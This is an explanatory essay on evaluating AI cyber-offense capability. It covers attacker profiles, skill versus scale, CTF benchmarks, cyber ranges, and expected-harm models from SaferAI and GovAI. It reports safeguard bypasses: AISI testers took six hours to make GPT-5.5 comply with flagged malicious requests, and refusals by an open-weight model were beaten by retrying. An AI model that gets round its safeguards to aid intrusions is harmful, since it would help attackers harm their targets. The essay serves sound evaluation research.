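# Expertise tests and scale tests in the evaluation of AI cyber-offense

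## Attackers, hacking tests and the two questions asked of AI

AI developers and government institutes test how well AI models can break into computer systems, since a model with that ability might help a criminal or a hostile state. The implications of a test result depend on the attacker. A person with little training in computer security who wants to break into one company, perhaps a former employer, might have plenty of free time but not know how to get past the login page. A criminal team of ten might know how to do every part of the job but need weeks for each break-in, so they can handle only a few victims at a time.

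An AI model could help both the beginner and the ten-person team. To help the beginner, it would have to do work that the beginner does not know how to do, which is called *skill substitution*. The team has the skills but lacks time. A *scale effect* occurs when a model takes over part of the team's work and lets the same ten people run more operations, including kinds they could already run by hand. An *attacker profile* describes an attacker by skill, staff, money, infrastructure (the servers and accounts from which an operation runs) and number of targets. Two profiles can differ only in skill or only in number of targets, and a test that is highly relevant to one may have little relevance to the other.

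### The stages of an intrusion

Analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin divided an intrusion into seven stages. AI evaluators have adopted the scheme, for example in Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). The attacker first gathers information about the target (reconnaissance), then prepares a tool (weaponization) and gets it to the target (delivery). The attacker next uses the tool to take advantage of a weakness and gain a foothold (exploitation), then makes the foothold last in order to return later (installation). The attacker then sets up a channel for sending instructions to the machines inside (command and control). In the final stage, the attacker carries out the purpose of the intrusion, such as copying files, locking them for ransom or damaging equipment ("actions on objectives").

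The first machine an attacker enters rarely holds what they want. Much of an attacker's work is therefore moving to other machines (lateral movement) and gaining wider permissions (privilege escalation).

An attacker has to complete every stage of an attack, which complicates any claim about what AI adds. A beginner who gets expert help with exploitation may get stuck again at the next stage, and a team that automates reconnaissance still has to spend time on all the other stages. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked for bottlenecks, meaning stages that require a lot of time, effort or knowledge, using records of real breaches and experts' estimates of those requirements. They also found that existing tests covered exploitation heavily but gave little coverage to reconnaissance, hiding from defenders and keeping long-term access.

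### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it can explain how a network works but cannot act on one. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as the model together with everything around it that allows it to act. The model reads a description of the situation and proposes an action, such as a command to run. Ordinary software runs the command and passes the output back to the model, which proposes the next action. This repeats until the agent reaches its goal or uses up its budget.

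The *scaffold* is the software that surrounds the model and gives it tools, memory and this loop. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats "scaffold" and "agent harness" as the same thing, whereas Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop. Anthropic's broader sense suits cyber testing better, because a change to either part can change the score. A score therefore describes the model and scaffold together. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, warns that developers equip their agents differently for these tests, which makes their results hard to compare.

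Public models come with protections against misuse, such as training to refuse harmful requests and monitoring of users. A test with these protections in place measures them as well as the model, so evaluators who want to know only what the model can do switch them off. This is called *safeguards-off testing*. The results describe an attacker who has got round the protections or never faced them. The latter is possible because some developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download. The British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can strip the safeguards from such models and run them where no developer can monitor them.

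### Three test designs and an experiment with people

A *capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge* is a self-contained hacking puzzle. Its author hides a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the player must recover it. Human hackers have competed in these challenges since the 1990s, so evaluators have some idea how hard they are for people. AISI sorts its own into four levels, from tasks for someone with a technical background but little security experience to those for specialists with at least ten years of experience.

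A *cyber range* is a simulated network in which the attacker must chain many steps to reach a goal. AISI built its ranges because even expert CTF challenges test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack involves dozens of steps over hours, days or weeks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, which testers call *assumed compromise*, so they don't test the work of getting in.

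In an *autonomous-campaign test*, AI agents pursue many targets with little human input, and the tester scores the yield across all of them. This design is less established. The Frontier Model Forum's catalogue of evaluation methods includes CTF exercises, cyber ranges and controlled trials, but not campaigns. Rodriguez and colleagues describe a similar idea, scalability metrics, which record whether an AI system can repeat a task across multiple targets.

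In an *uplift study*, researchers give one group of people AI assistance and a comparison group other resources, such as a search engine, then compare how well the groups perform. They usually assign people to the groups at random, so that a difference in performance reflects the AI rather than the skill of the people who received it.

Two quantities help in reading the results. *Cost per success* is the average cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. If a run costs $50 and one run in four reaches the goal, a success costs $200. *Operator hours per target* is the human working time that one operation needs. Either can be low while the other is high. An agent may be cheap to run and still need an experienced person to watch it, and for a team with money but few staff, that person's time is scarcer than money.

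CTF challenges only loosely match the case of unskilled attackers, and ranges and campaign tests only loosely match attacks in large numbers, though readers usually take the results as evidence about them. When an agent solves a CTF challenge by itself, no unskilled person takes part, and a cyber range normally contains a single victim.

### Missing skill and missing hours

The two questions about AI and cyberattacks are therefore whether AI makes up for skill that an attacker lacks, and whether it removes the limit that human working time sets on the number of operations. Rodriguez and colleagues list both effects among the risks of frontier AI. They call the first "capability uplift" (more actors able to launch sophisticated attacks) and the second "throughput uplift" (attacks at greater scale and speed).

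The two questions can have very different answers, as some invented figures show. A team of ten people working forty hours a week has 400 hours between them. If an operation takes 800 operator hours, the team finishes 26 a year. If AI cuts that to 80 hours, the team finishes 260 a year, although its members are no more skilled than before. The same saving does not help the beginner, who could not finish an operation in any number of hours. Now suppose instead that AI supplies expert judgement at the step where the beginner always fails, but saves no time. The beginner gets into the company, while the team, which already had that judgement, still finishes 26 operations a year.

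An agent that can complete an intrusion without a human does not necessarily remove the limits on scale. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts human-assisted attacks, limited by the expertise and availability of operators, with fully autonomous systems that could work continuously and on several targets at once. But someone still has to choose the victims, maintain the servers, check what the agents report and negotiate the ransom. If that takes 300 of the original 800 hours, an agent that does all the rest unaided raises the team's ceiling from 26 operations a year to about 69, which is a serious increase but far from unlimited. A test of one autonomous intrusion would not measure those 300 hours, or show whether defenders who notice one attack can use what they learn to stop the others.

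The two limits interact. Skilled people work faster, so skill lowers operator hours per target, and money can buy either skill or hours. Rodriguez and colleagues combine both limits in their argument that AI lowers the cost of attack stages that used to demand time, expertise or expensive tools, but their proposed measurements keep the two separate. They would record the expertise a person still needs when using AI, which concerns skill; completion time and repetition across targets, which concern scale; and the success rate, which bears on both.

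### The 2018 account of expanding threats

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had already distinguished an increase in the number of attackers from an increase in the number of attacks. They expected progress in AI to expand the set of actors who can carry out a given attack, the rate at which those actors can carry it out, and the set of plausible targets. They knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack at the time, so they based their forecast on the general properties of AI systems.

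They call an AI system "efficient" if, once trained and deployed, it completes a task more quickly or cheaply than a human could, and "scalable" if more computing power or more copies of the system would let it complete the task many more times. When efficient systems spread, more people can afford to carry out the attack. If the systems are also scalable, attackers who already had the resources can attack far more often. The wider choice of targets follows from both developments, because a small firm may be worth an hour of computing even if it would never be worth a month of an expert's time.

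Brundage and colleagues used spear phishing as their main illustration. Spear phishing uses deceptive messages written for a particular recipient, and the best of them take skilled labour because the attacker has to research the victim's contacts and write something plausible. If AI automated parts of that labour, an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language, which would be skill substitution. An attacker who could already write such messages might send them in bulk, which would be a scale effect. Brundage and colleagues also described a trade-off between reach and effectiveness, which they expected AI to reduce. Generic phishing, for example, reaches many people but fools few of them.

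The argument about new attackers rests on cost, but a person who can afford a tool may still not know how to use it. Whether the tool makes up for that lack of knowledge needs to be tested by experiment. For cyberattacks, the authors worried more about scale, because an attacker with a given amount of skill and resources could launch larger and more numerous attacks. Later risk models include both the number of attackers and the scale of their attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example, multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attempts.

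### Four combinations of skill and scale

Even without AI, the economics of cybercrime treats scale as a separate variable from the attacker's skill. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguishes attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked from attacks that need effort for each victim. Attackers of the second kind reach far fewer people, so they must pick unusually valuable ones, which helps explain why so many careless internet users come to no harm. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, adds that criminals who work for money have to make a profit on average, so many technically possible attacks are of no use to them.

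All four combinations of skill and reach are possible. The beginner with a grudge against one company has low skill and a single target. At high skill and few targets stand operations such as Stuxnet, the software that disrupted Iran's nuclear programme, and the attack on the Ukrainian power grid; Brundage and colleagues cite both as finely targeted work by states. They also report a case of high skill and many targets, in which Russian hackers sent expertly tailored messages to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department. They thought that this had probably taken significant time and effort, and that automation could have carried it further. (The figure counts recipients. The number of accounts or machines that the hackers actually got into would be smaller.)

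Low-skill attacks on many targets used to mean crude mass mailings, but a recent case went deeper into its victims' networks. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, describes an individual or small group, probably after money, who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about six weeks. AWS rates the attacker's own technical ability as low to medium, and the operation as broad in scale but shallow in depth. The attacker could not work out what to do when an attempt went wrong, and usually failed against well-protected networks and moved on to easier ones. AWS believes that an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. It inferred this from files the attacker had left on an open server, and could not observe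 what the same attacker would have managed without AI. The failures are better documented, since the attacker's own notes record them.

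## How expertise and scale enter the expected harm

To compare a gain in skill with a gain in scale, a risk modeller needs a common unit. The usual choice is expected harm, the average damage that a kind of attack causes in a year. The research organisation SaferAI calculates it in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by multiplying four factors:

*expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success*

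An actor can be one person or a group, and attempts are counted per year. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the formula, which they also intend for other AI risks such as biological weapons. They keep the factors separate because AI can affect each one differently.

Skill substitution mainly raises the probability of success, since an attacker who used to fail at one step may now get through it. It can also add actors, because people who saw no point in trying may start, and it can raise the harm per success if attackers become able to break into richer companies. The scale effect increases the number of attempts per actor.

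SaferAI also reports a combined measure, "volume uplift", which multiplies the number of actors by the attempts per actor and compares the result with the figure before AI. A thousand beginners who each try once raise this measure as much as an established gang that launches a thousand extra attacks. Separating skill from scale therefore requires looking at the two factors individually.

### An invented comparison

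The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 weak actors each make 2 attempts a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause $50,000 of harm per success. Suppose also that 20 capable groups each make 30 attempts a year, succeed 20% of the time and cause $1 million of harm per success. Suppose AI then raises the weak actors' success rate fivefold and the capable groups' number of attempts tenfold.

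| | Weak actors, five times the success rate | Capable groups, ten times the attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Successes a year before AI | 20 | 120 |
| Successes a year with AI | 100 | 1,200 |
| Annual harm before AI | $1 million | $120 million |
| Annual harm with AI | $5 million | $1.2 billion |
| Added harm | $4 million | $1.08 billion |

The groups add 270 times as much harm as the weak actors, mostly because they were already doing far more damage. Expected harm is a product, so a fivefold rise in any one factor has the same effect. A fivefold rise adds four times the original harm, and a tenfold rise adds nine times. The weak actors would add more than the groups only if they were causing more than $270 million of harm a year before AI.

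Other inputs reverse the ranking. If there are 100,000 weak actors and each success costs the victim $500,000, they cause $1 billion in harm before AI. The fivefold rise in success then adds $4 billion, while the groups still add $1.08 billion. The ranking can also reverse with the original populations. If AI gave the weak actors the same 20% success rate as the groups, and fear of the police limited the groups to 10% more attempts, the weak actors would add $19 million in harm and the groups $12 million.

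Multiplying a baseline does not work for people who could not attempt an attack before AI. SaferAI gives the example of amateurs who attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The number of such attackers and the number of their attempts both start at zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. The modeller has to choose new absolute numbers, with no record of past attacks as a guide. The most dramatic form of skill substitution is therefore the hardest to estimate with this method.

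### How SaferAI built its nine models

Each of SaferAI's nine models combines a kind of attacker, a kind of target and a kind of attack. They range from an amateur who redirects invoice payments through phishing to a leading state's cyber unit that steals weapons designs. The others cover theft of data for extortion, the sale of stolen login details, attacks that knock a bank's services offline, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity suppliers.

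The researchers first estimated the harm in a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, security companies' reports and past cases. One expert reviewed each model. To estimate the probability of success, the researchers divided the attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 categories. They kept the steps whose failure would end the attack. The attacker has to complete all of these steps, so their probabilities multiply.

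Their published example concerns ransomware groups of about ten people that attack small and medium-sized companies. With 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of harm per success, the harm comes to $102 million a year. The 6.4% covers only the technical steps, not the final step of getting the victim to pay, which succeeds about 30% of the time. Each technical step has an estimated chance of success of at least 50%, so perfect help with any one of them could at most double the 6.4%. But a beginner who gets through one step only once in a hundred tries could succeed up to a hundred times as often with help on that step, provided they can manage the others.

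The models use two benchmarks to represent AI capability. Cybench consists of 40 CTF challenges, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that had earned their reporters payments from companies. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to imagine an attacker whose AI could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts then estimated each factor for that attacker.

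For the small-company ransomware model, the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts make separate estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part, and each had to give about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. For the other eight models, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five imaginary experts. A simulation then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total harm.

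The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare their estimates with those of the human experts. The two sets of probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower. The eight models without human estimates are therefore least reliable on the number of actors and attempts, which matter most for scale.

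The choice of benchmarks is a further weakness. SaferAI infers the number of attempts per group from BountyBench, assuming that greater skill in the early steps of an attack comes with more attempts. But neither benchmark measures how many hours a human operator would save, so the estimated scale effect depends almost entirely on the judgement of the experts, human or simulated.

### What the models estimated

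The estimated harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine models. The best Cybench result the researchers used for that date was 55% of tasks solved. The estimates rose again with an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. In the models, AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones, and none of the four factors was the main cause of the increase across all nine.

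The probability of success rose in every model except those for data theft and espionage. The total number of attacks rose most for phishing and data theft, which individuals or very small groups carry out. Attempts per actor were not the largest contributor to the change in any model. In their explanations, the simulated experts mentioned the danger of attracting the police and the lack of servers and other infrastructure for more attacks.

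The estimated harm was lower with AI than without it in two models, for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of that time could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. The researchers also found a statistical cause, which was that the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI. This cut off the high values and lowered the average. These decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI fails to help such attackers.

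The small-company ransomware model is the only one for which SaferAI published detailed figures with AI. The table gives the most likely values, and those with AI come from the simulated experts.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves all benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Success at getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
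| Success at moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The changes are small compared with the uncertainty. For an AI that solves every task, the range for attempts per group runs from 72 to 712. The human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. SaferAI warns against using the exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree. One of the main disagreements in the Delphi study was about how many more attacks a group would launch. Some experts thought that AI could greatly reduce the technical work, which takes up most of a group's time. Others doubted that groups would want to attack so much more often.

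### The limit set by working hours

Part of that disagreement is about arithmetic. Let *H* be the operator hours that a team has available, *h* the operator hours that one target needs without AI, and *a* the share of those hours that AI takes over. The number of targets that the team can handle is

*targets = H / ((1 − a)h)*

If each target takes 40 hours of work, a team with 200 hours can handle 5 targets without AI. If AI does 90% of the work, each target takes 4 hours of the team's time, and the team can handle 50. If AI does 99%, each takes 24 minutes, and the team can handle 500.

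The first 90% of automation therefore adds 45 targets, and the next 9 percentage points add 450. The remaining human work limits the team, and going from 90% to 99% cuts that work to a tenth. In the middle of the range, a percentage point adds little. Going from 50% to 51% raises the ceiling from 10 targets to about 10.2, whereas going from 98% to 99% raises it from 250 to 500. Computer scientists know the same relation as Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a program that cannot be sped up limits the speed of the whole.

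Small errors in measuring the automated share thus become large errors in the ceiling. An investigator who puts the share at 99% when it is 97% would expect 500 targets instead of 167. Rare interruptions are also easy to overlook. Suppose that AI does 99% of the routine work, but one operation in twenty goes wrong and takes a person 20 hours to fix. That adds an average of one hour per target, so the team can handle about 143 targets, fewer than a third of the 500 given by the formula.

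SaferAI made a similar calculation, in days, for its ransomware groups. It assumed that half of all attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days, which the researchers rounded up to 5. With six of the ten members working on attacks and the other four maintaining tools and servers, the group could launch six attacks a week. The researchers thought this was too many for such a small group to organise, so they halved it to three a week, or about 150 a year. Two other methods, one based on records of successful attacks and one on how often a gang needs a payment to stay motivated, gave 350 and 400 a year, and the researchers settled on 200.

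Accounting for coordination alone halved the estimate, before the calculation included AI. A group that used AI to prepare sixty attacks a week would have far more to coordinate, and unless AI also did that work, the simple formula would overstate the group's reach.

The formula can also be run backwards on SaferAI's results. If working hours were the only limit, a rise from 200 to 250 attempts would mean that AI had taken over just 20% of the operators' work, which is low for an AI that can solve every task in both benchmarks. Either the simulated experts thought that most of the work lay outside what the benchmarks test, or they expected fear of detection and lack of infrastructure to hold the groups back. Better AI could take over the work outside the benchmarks, but a group that fears the police might stay at 250 attempts however much time it saved.

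### Which victims are worth attacking

A team that can attack 500 targets will do so only if 500 victims are worth the effort. Herley's 2010 distinction between attacks that require effort for each victim and attacks that do not helps explain what changes here.

If an operator's time in the earlier 40-hour operation is worth $50 an hour (an invented figure), each target costs $2,000. If one attempt in five succeeds, a successful attack has to bring in more than $10,000 to make a profit, so anyone who would pay less is safe from this attacker. By contrast, if a mass mailing costs $1,000 to reach 100,000 people and only ten of them lose $200 each, the sender still makes a profit of $1,000, without needing to know in advance which ten will fall for it.

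Automation moves the first kind of attack towards the second. At 90% automation, labour costs $200 per target and the attacker needs to make $1,000 from each success. At 99%, these figures fall to $20 and $100. Computing costs are extra and may by then exceed labour costs, so the cost per success becomes important. Many small firms would become profitable targets.

But these new victims would be poorer than the old ones, so the average harm per success would fall as attempts increased. In the first invented comparison, the capable groups added 5,400 attempts and $1.08 billion of harm, assuming each new victim lost as much as the old ones. If each new victim loses $200,000 instead, the same attempts add $216 million.

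However, the victim's loss need not fall as fast as the attacker's income, so a company that is barely worth attacking can still suffer badly. In SaferAI's model of ransomware without AI, recovery costs the victim $650,000 on average, about four times the average ransom of $165,000 (which counts the 70% of victims who pay nothing).

### Malware that spreads by itself

The operator-time formula assumes that each new victim requires some human work. This assumption fails for a computer worm, which is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next. Its author does not have to break into each machine separately, so one success by an expert can reach a very large number of victims.

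In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) study worms that destroy or lock data. They estimate that two such worms in 2017 caused about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya) of damage, and that worse versions could have caused around $100 billion.

They argue that one difficult task, developing an "elite exploit", stops most people who would like to release such a worm. An elite exploit is code that can break into widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and needs no mistake by the victim. The events of 2017 support this. In April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits of this kind that the US National Security Agency had developed, and both worms used them within two months. Most of the experts and forecasters whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed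 also thought the exploit was much harder to develop than the rest of a worm.

The evidence is less clear for people working alone. States carried out the recent major worm attacks, and states have many skills besides exploit development. Individual hackers often released worms between 1998 and 2005, but computers were easier to attack then. These older cases are better evidence that individuals would be willing to release a worm than that they now lack only an exploit.

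To estimate the risk, Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the probability that its members are able to launch a worm by the probability that at least one of them would be willing to. If the result for class *i* is *pᵢ*, the probability of an attack by any class is

*P(attack) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)*

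Multiplying this by the damage from one attack gives the expected harm. The formula leaves out the number of attempts per actor because a single release can be enough. The damage term includes the scale of the attack.

They then imagine a study which finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone for three months, to develop an elite exploit. By default, they also assume that anyone can download the AI model and use it without safeguards. Under these assumptions, their damage model puts the added damage from the first major worm at roughly $1–10 billion a year. The survey respondents' median estimate of the chance of at least one $10 billion attack in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 8 experts and 13 forecasters answered the first round of the survey, and 4 experts and 13 forecasters answered the second, so the figures are accurate to within an order of magnitude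 at best.

The number of people who gain the ability matters especially for worms. Based on the survey, Halstead and Righetti put the number of moderately skilled hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so a quarter of them would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of releasing a worm in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one release that year would be 22% with 2,500 people and 92% with 25,000. The GovAI model has no separate term for the number of people in a class, and Halstead and Righetti say in a footnote that it might have been better to include one.

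For this kind of attack, skill substitution can cause harm on a huge scale even if AI saves no operator hours. The most relevant tests would measure whether AI can develop an elite exploit and whether a moderately skilled person can do so with its help. A test that counts how many separate networks an agent can attack would miss this danger. The median expert expected AI to reach the level of the imagined study in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Both forecasts came before Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which was much better at developing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now consider the forecasts conservative.

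### Factors that depend on one another

Multiplying the four factors is straightforward if changing one doesn't change the others, but in practice they affect each other. If attacks succeed more often, crime pays better and attracts more people, as SaferAI notes. The newcomers may be less skilled than existing attackers, which lowers the average success rate. More attacks also give defenders more to learn from, and attackers run out of the best victims first.

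These effects can be large. In the invented comparison, ten times as many attempts raised the annual harm the groups caused from $120 million to $1.2 billion. If better defences halved the success rate and poorer victims halved the harm per success, the total would be $300 million, which is two and a half times the original harm instead of ten times.

SaferAI's method accounts for some of this dependence. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step assuming the previous step succeeded. Each draw in the simulation takes all its values from one expert, so if that expert is pessimistic about several factors, the draw is pessimistic about all of them. But the model doesn't adjust the number of attackers for profits, or the success rate for the number of attacks. The estimates include such effects only if the experts considered them.

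Some of the ransomware experts thought the hardest part of joining the business was being accepted by a ransomware operator, since the LockBit gang had asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work without a known gang, although victims may not take threats from an unknown attacker seriously. If the first view is right, higher profits would attract fewer attackers than the economic argument suggests.

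SaferAI left improvements in defence out of its first models because it expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. It says the models can be extended to include these improvements. The simplification is reasonable while attackers are ahead, but it is harder to justify in a forecast over several years, because defenders would have time to respond.

A shortage of victims seems less pressing for ransomware. SaferAI counts tens of millions of small and medium-sized companies worldwide and reports that 10% of devices may still lack a security update four months after its release. Its ten groups together make 2,000 attempts a year, and even a hundred times as many would reach only a small fraction of these companies. Victims could run short sooner among companies that have both a weakness the group can use and enough money to pay.

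Halstead and Righetti avoid part of the problem by modelling only the first major worm. They found it too difficult to model the effects of a first attack on later ones, since it might lead companies to improve their security or might inspire imitators. They did ask respondents to estimate the total damage from all data-damaging worms in 2026, and the median estimate rose two- to fivefold in the AI scenario. For that estimate, respondents had to judge for themselves how a first attack would change the chances of a second.

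Murray and colleagues point out that numerical forecasts can at least be checked. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses don't rise, its makers know they have to review it. They could not tell from yearly losses alone which factor they got wrong, since losses could stay flat because attackers gained little from AI or because they gained a lot and defenders kept up.

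## Capture-the-flag tests and what a solved challenge says about unskilled attackers

SaferAI bases its estimates partly on scores from CTF challenges, but no attacker takes part in those tests. How much we can infer about a beginner from a high score therefore depends on which parts of the beginner's job the test includes.

### One test from start to finish

AISI's set of CTF challenges, which it calls its narrow cyber suite, is a good example because AISI has published most of the settings. Some tasks require reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Others involve flawed encryption or insecure websites.

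AISI gives the model a simple scaffold and a standard budget per attempt of 2.5 million *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the limit is deliberately low. This keeps results comparable over time, but they understate what the models could do with more tokens and a better scaffold.

Recent models get five attempts at each task. An attempt succeeds if the model recovers the flag, and the score is the average success rate. The flag is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work.

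Some other testers count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, which can give a much higher score. A model that succeeds half the time at every task would score 50% under AISI's method and about 97% under the any-of-five method. A model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest would score 50% under both.

The scaffold also affects the score. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its staff spent two weeks improving one leading model's scaffold and raised the model's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent needed only about 13% as many tokens as the original to reach a 25% success rate. A beginner would have to find or build an equally good scaffold to get the same results from the same model.

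### Difficulty in years of experience

AISI labels each task by the experience a person would typically need to solve it. The table shows how many tasks are at each level in a 70-task version of the suite, which AISI uses for comparisons with older models. The full suite has 96 tasks.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background (a data analyst, for example) but little security experience | 18 |
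| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice tasks. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt at the two harder levels and 2.5 million at the two easier ones.

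OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 71.4% at expert level and 99% at practitioner level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos Preview scored 68.6% at expert level in that comparison, so the gap between the two models was within the margin of error. AISI had first reported 73% for Mythos Preview, and The Decoder doesn't explain the change. The basic tasks no longer separate the leading models, which have all fully solved them since at least February 2026.

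AISI also estimates how many hours each task would take an expert, up to 12 for the longest. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With only 2.5 million tokens per attempt, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. But GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts at expert tasks. Evidently, tasks that take people a long time don't always need rare expertise, and a model can be better at long tasks than at ones that need such expertise.

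Both labels describe people, but AISI points out that AI easily completes some tasks that humans find hard and struggles with others that humans do quickly. A model that solves an expert task has done one thing that usually takes a person ten years of experience, but it may lack other abilities the person would have gained in that time, such as knowing which of a company's systems are worth attacking.

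### From a solved challenge to an unskilled attacker

To get from "the model solved an expert task" to "an unskilled person can now do expert work", one needs at least six premises:

1. The model can do the technical work.
2. The person can obtain the model, get past any safeguards and run it as an agent.
3. The person can state the goal in a way that the agent can act on.
4. The person can recognise whether the agent has succeeded.
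5. The person can recover when something goes wrong.
6. The person can connect the result to a real target.

A CTF test checks the first premise. It also checks part of the fifth, because the agent has to correct its mistakes within its budget. The people who design and run the test handle everything else.

The second premise has become easier to satisfy. AISI's testers took six hours to find a way to make GPT-5.5 comply with every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI has since updated the safeguards, and a beginner would probably have needed longer. But a beginner can also download an open-weight model. AISI found that one of these, GLM-5.2, performed about as well at all four levels as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Another, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by retrying a few times.

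The third premise may not hold because the testers write the instructions, and a beginner might not know what to ask for. Rodriguez and colleagues gave their model the attacker's goal, details of the system and directions for using the tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, provides some evidence that this matters. Detailed guidance generally raised the success rates of the agents it tested, and writing such guidance takes knowledge that a beginner lacks. In some cases, though, an agent succeeded with simple guidance after failing with a detailed write-up, so expert instructions may matter less as models improve.

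The flag satisfies the fourth premise because it proves that the attempt worked. Real systems rarely provide such clear proof. If an attack needs five expert steps and the agent succeeds at each one 73% of the time, it has a 21% chance of completing all five. If the person can tell when a step has failed and have the agent repeat it once, the chance rises to 68%. This assumes that the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, which is too optimistic for tasks that a model can never solve. A person who cannot tell success from failure loses most of that benefit, and may also believe an agent that wrongly reports success.

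The low-skilled attacker whom AWS described was weak at recovering from errors. Liu and colleagues saw a similar weakness in their agents, which typically solved a challenge on the first try or not at all, and failed to debug their work or change strategy after an error. If neither the person nor the agent can recover, the attack ends at the first serious problem. A better agent can recover when the person can't, so the fifth premise depends less on human skill than it used to.

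The sixth premise is the furthest from what a CTF challenge tests. The player knows that the system has a weakness, because otherwise there would be no challenge. Liu and colleagues call this a "presumption of guilt". In their other test, PACEbench, some networks mix vulnerable machines with safe ones, and the agent has to work out which are vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 59% of the challenges with a single vulnerable machine but scored 37% on the networks of several machines. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 47% to 16%. The safe machines may not account for the whole drop, because there were only 17 single-machine challenges and seven with several machines, and larger networks are harder to search anyway. Even so, an attacker who picks an arbitrary company has to find out which machines, if any, are vulnerable before any expert skill becomes useful.

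These gaps do not prove that beginners gain little. A good model might supply several of the missing premises itself by asking what the user wants, explaining what it has found and suggesting the next step. Measuring how much beginners gain requires human participants, as in the experiments run by the research organisation RAND, however hard the test is. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the range unaided, but that AISI did not measure how much they could help a human attacker.

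### Google DeepMind's link between challenges and costs

A CTF score would be more informative if it came with an estimate of how much the solved task matters in a real attack. Rodriguez and colleagues tried to provide such an estimate in 2025. Their scores are now out of date, but their design is still useful.

They started with a catalogue by Google's Threat Intelligence Group of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, in over 20 countries. From these and other records, they selected seven patterns of attack: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, two ways of abusing flaws in websites, and attacks through undisclosed software flaws. They favoured patterns that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI.

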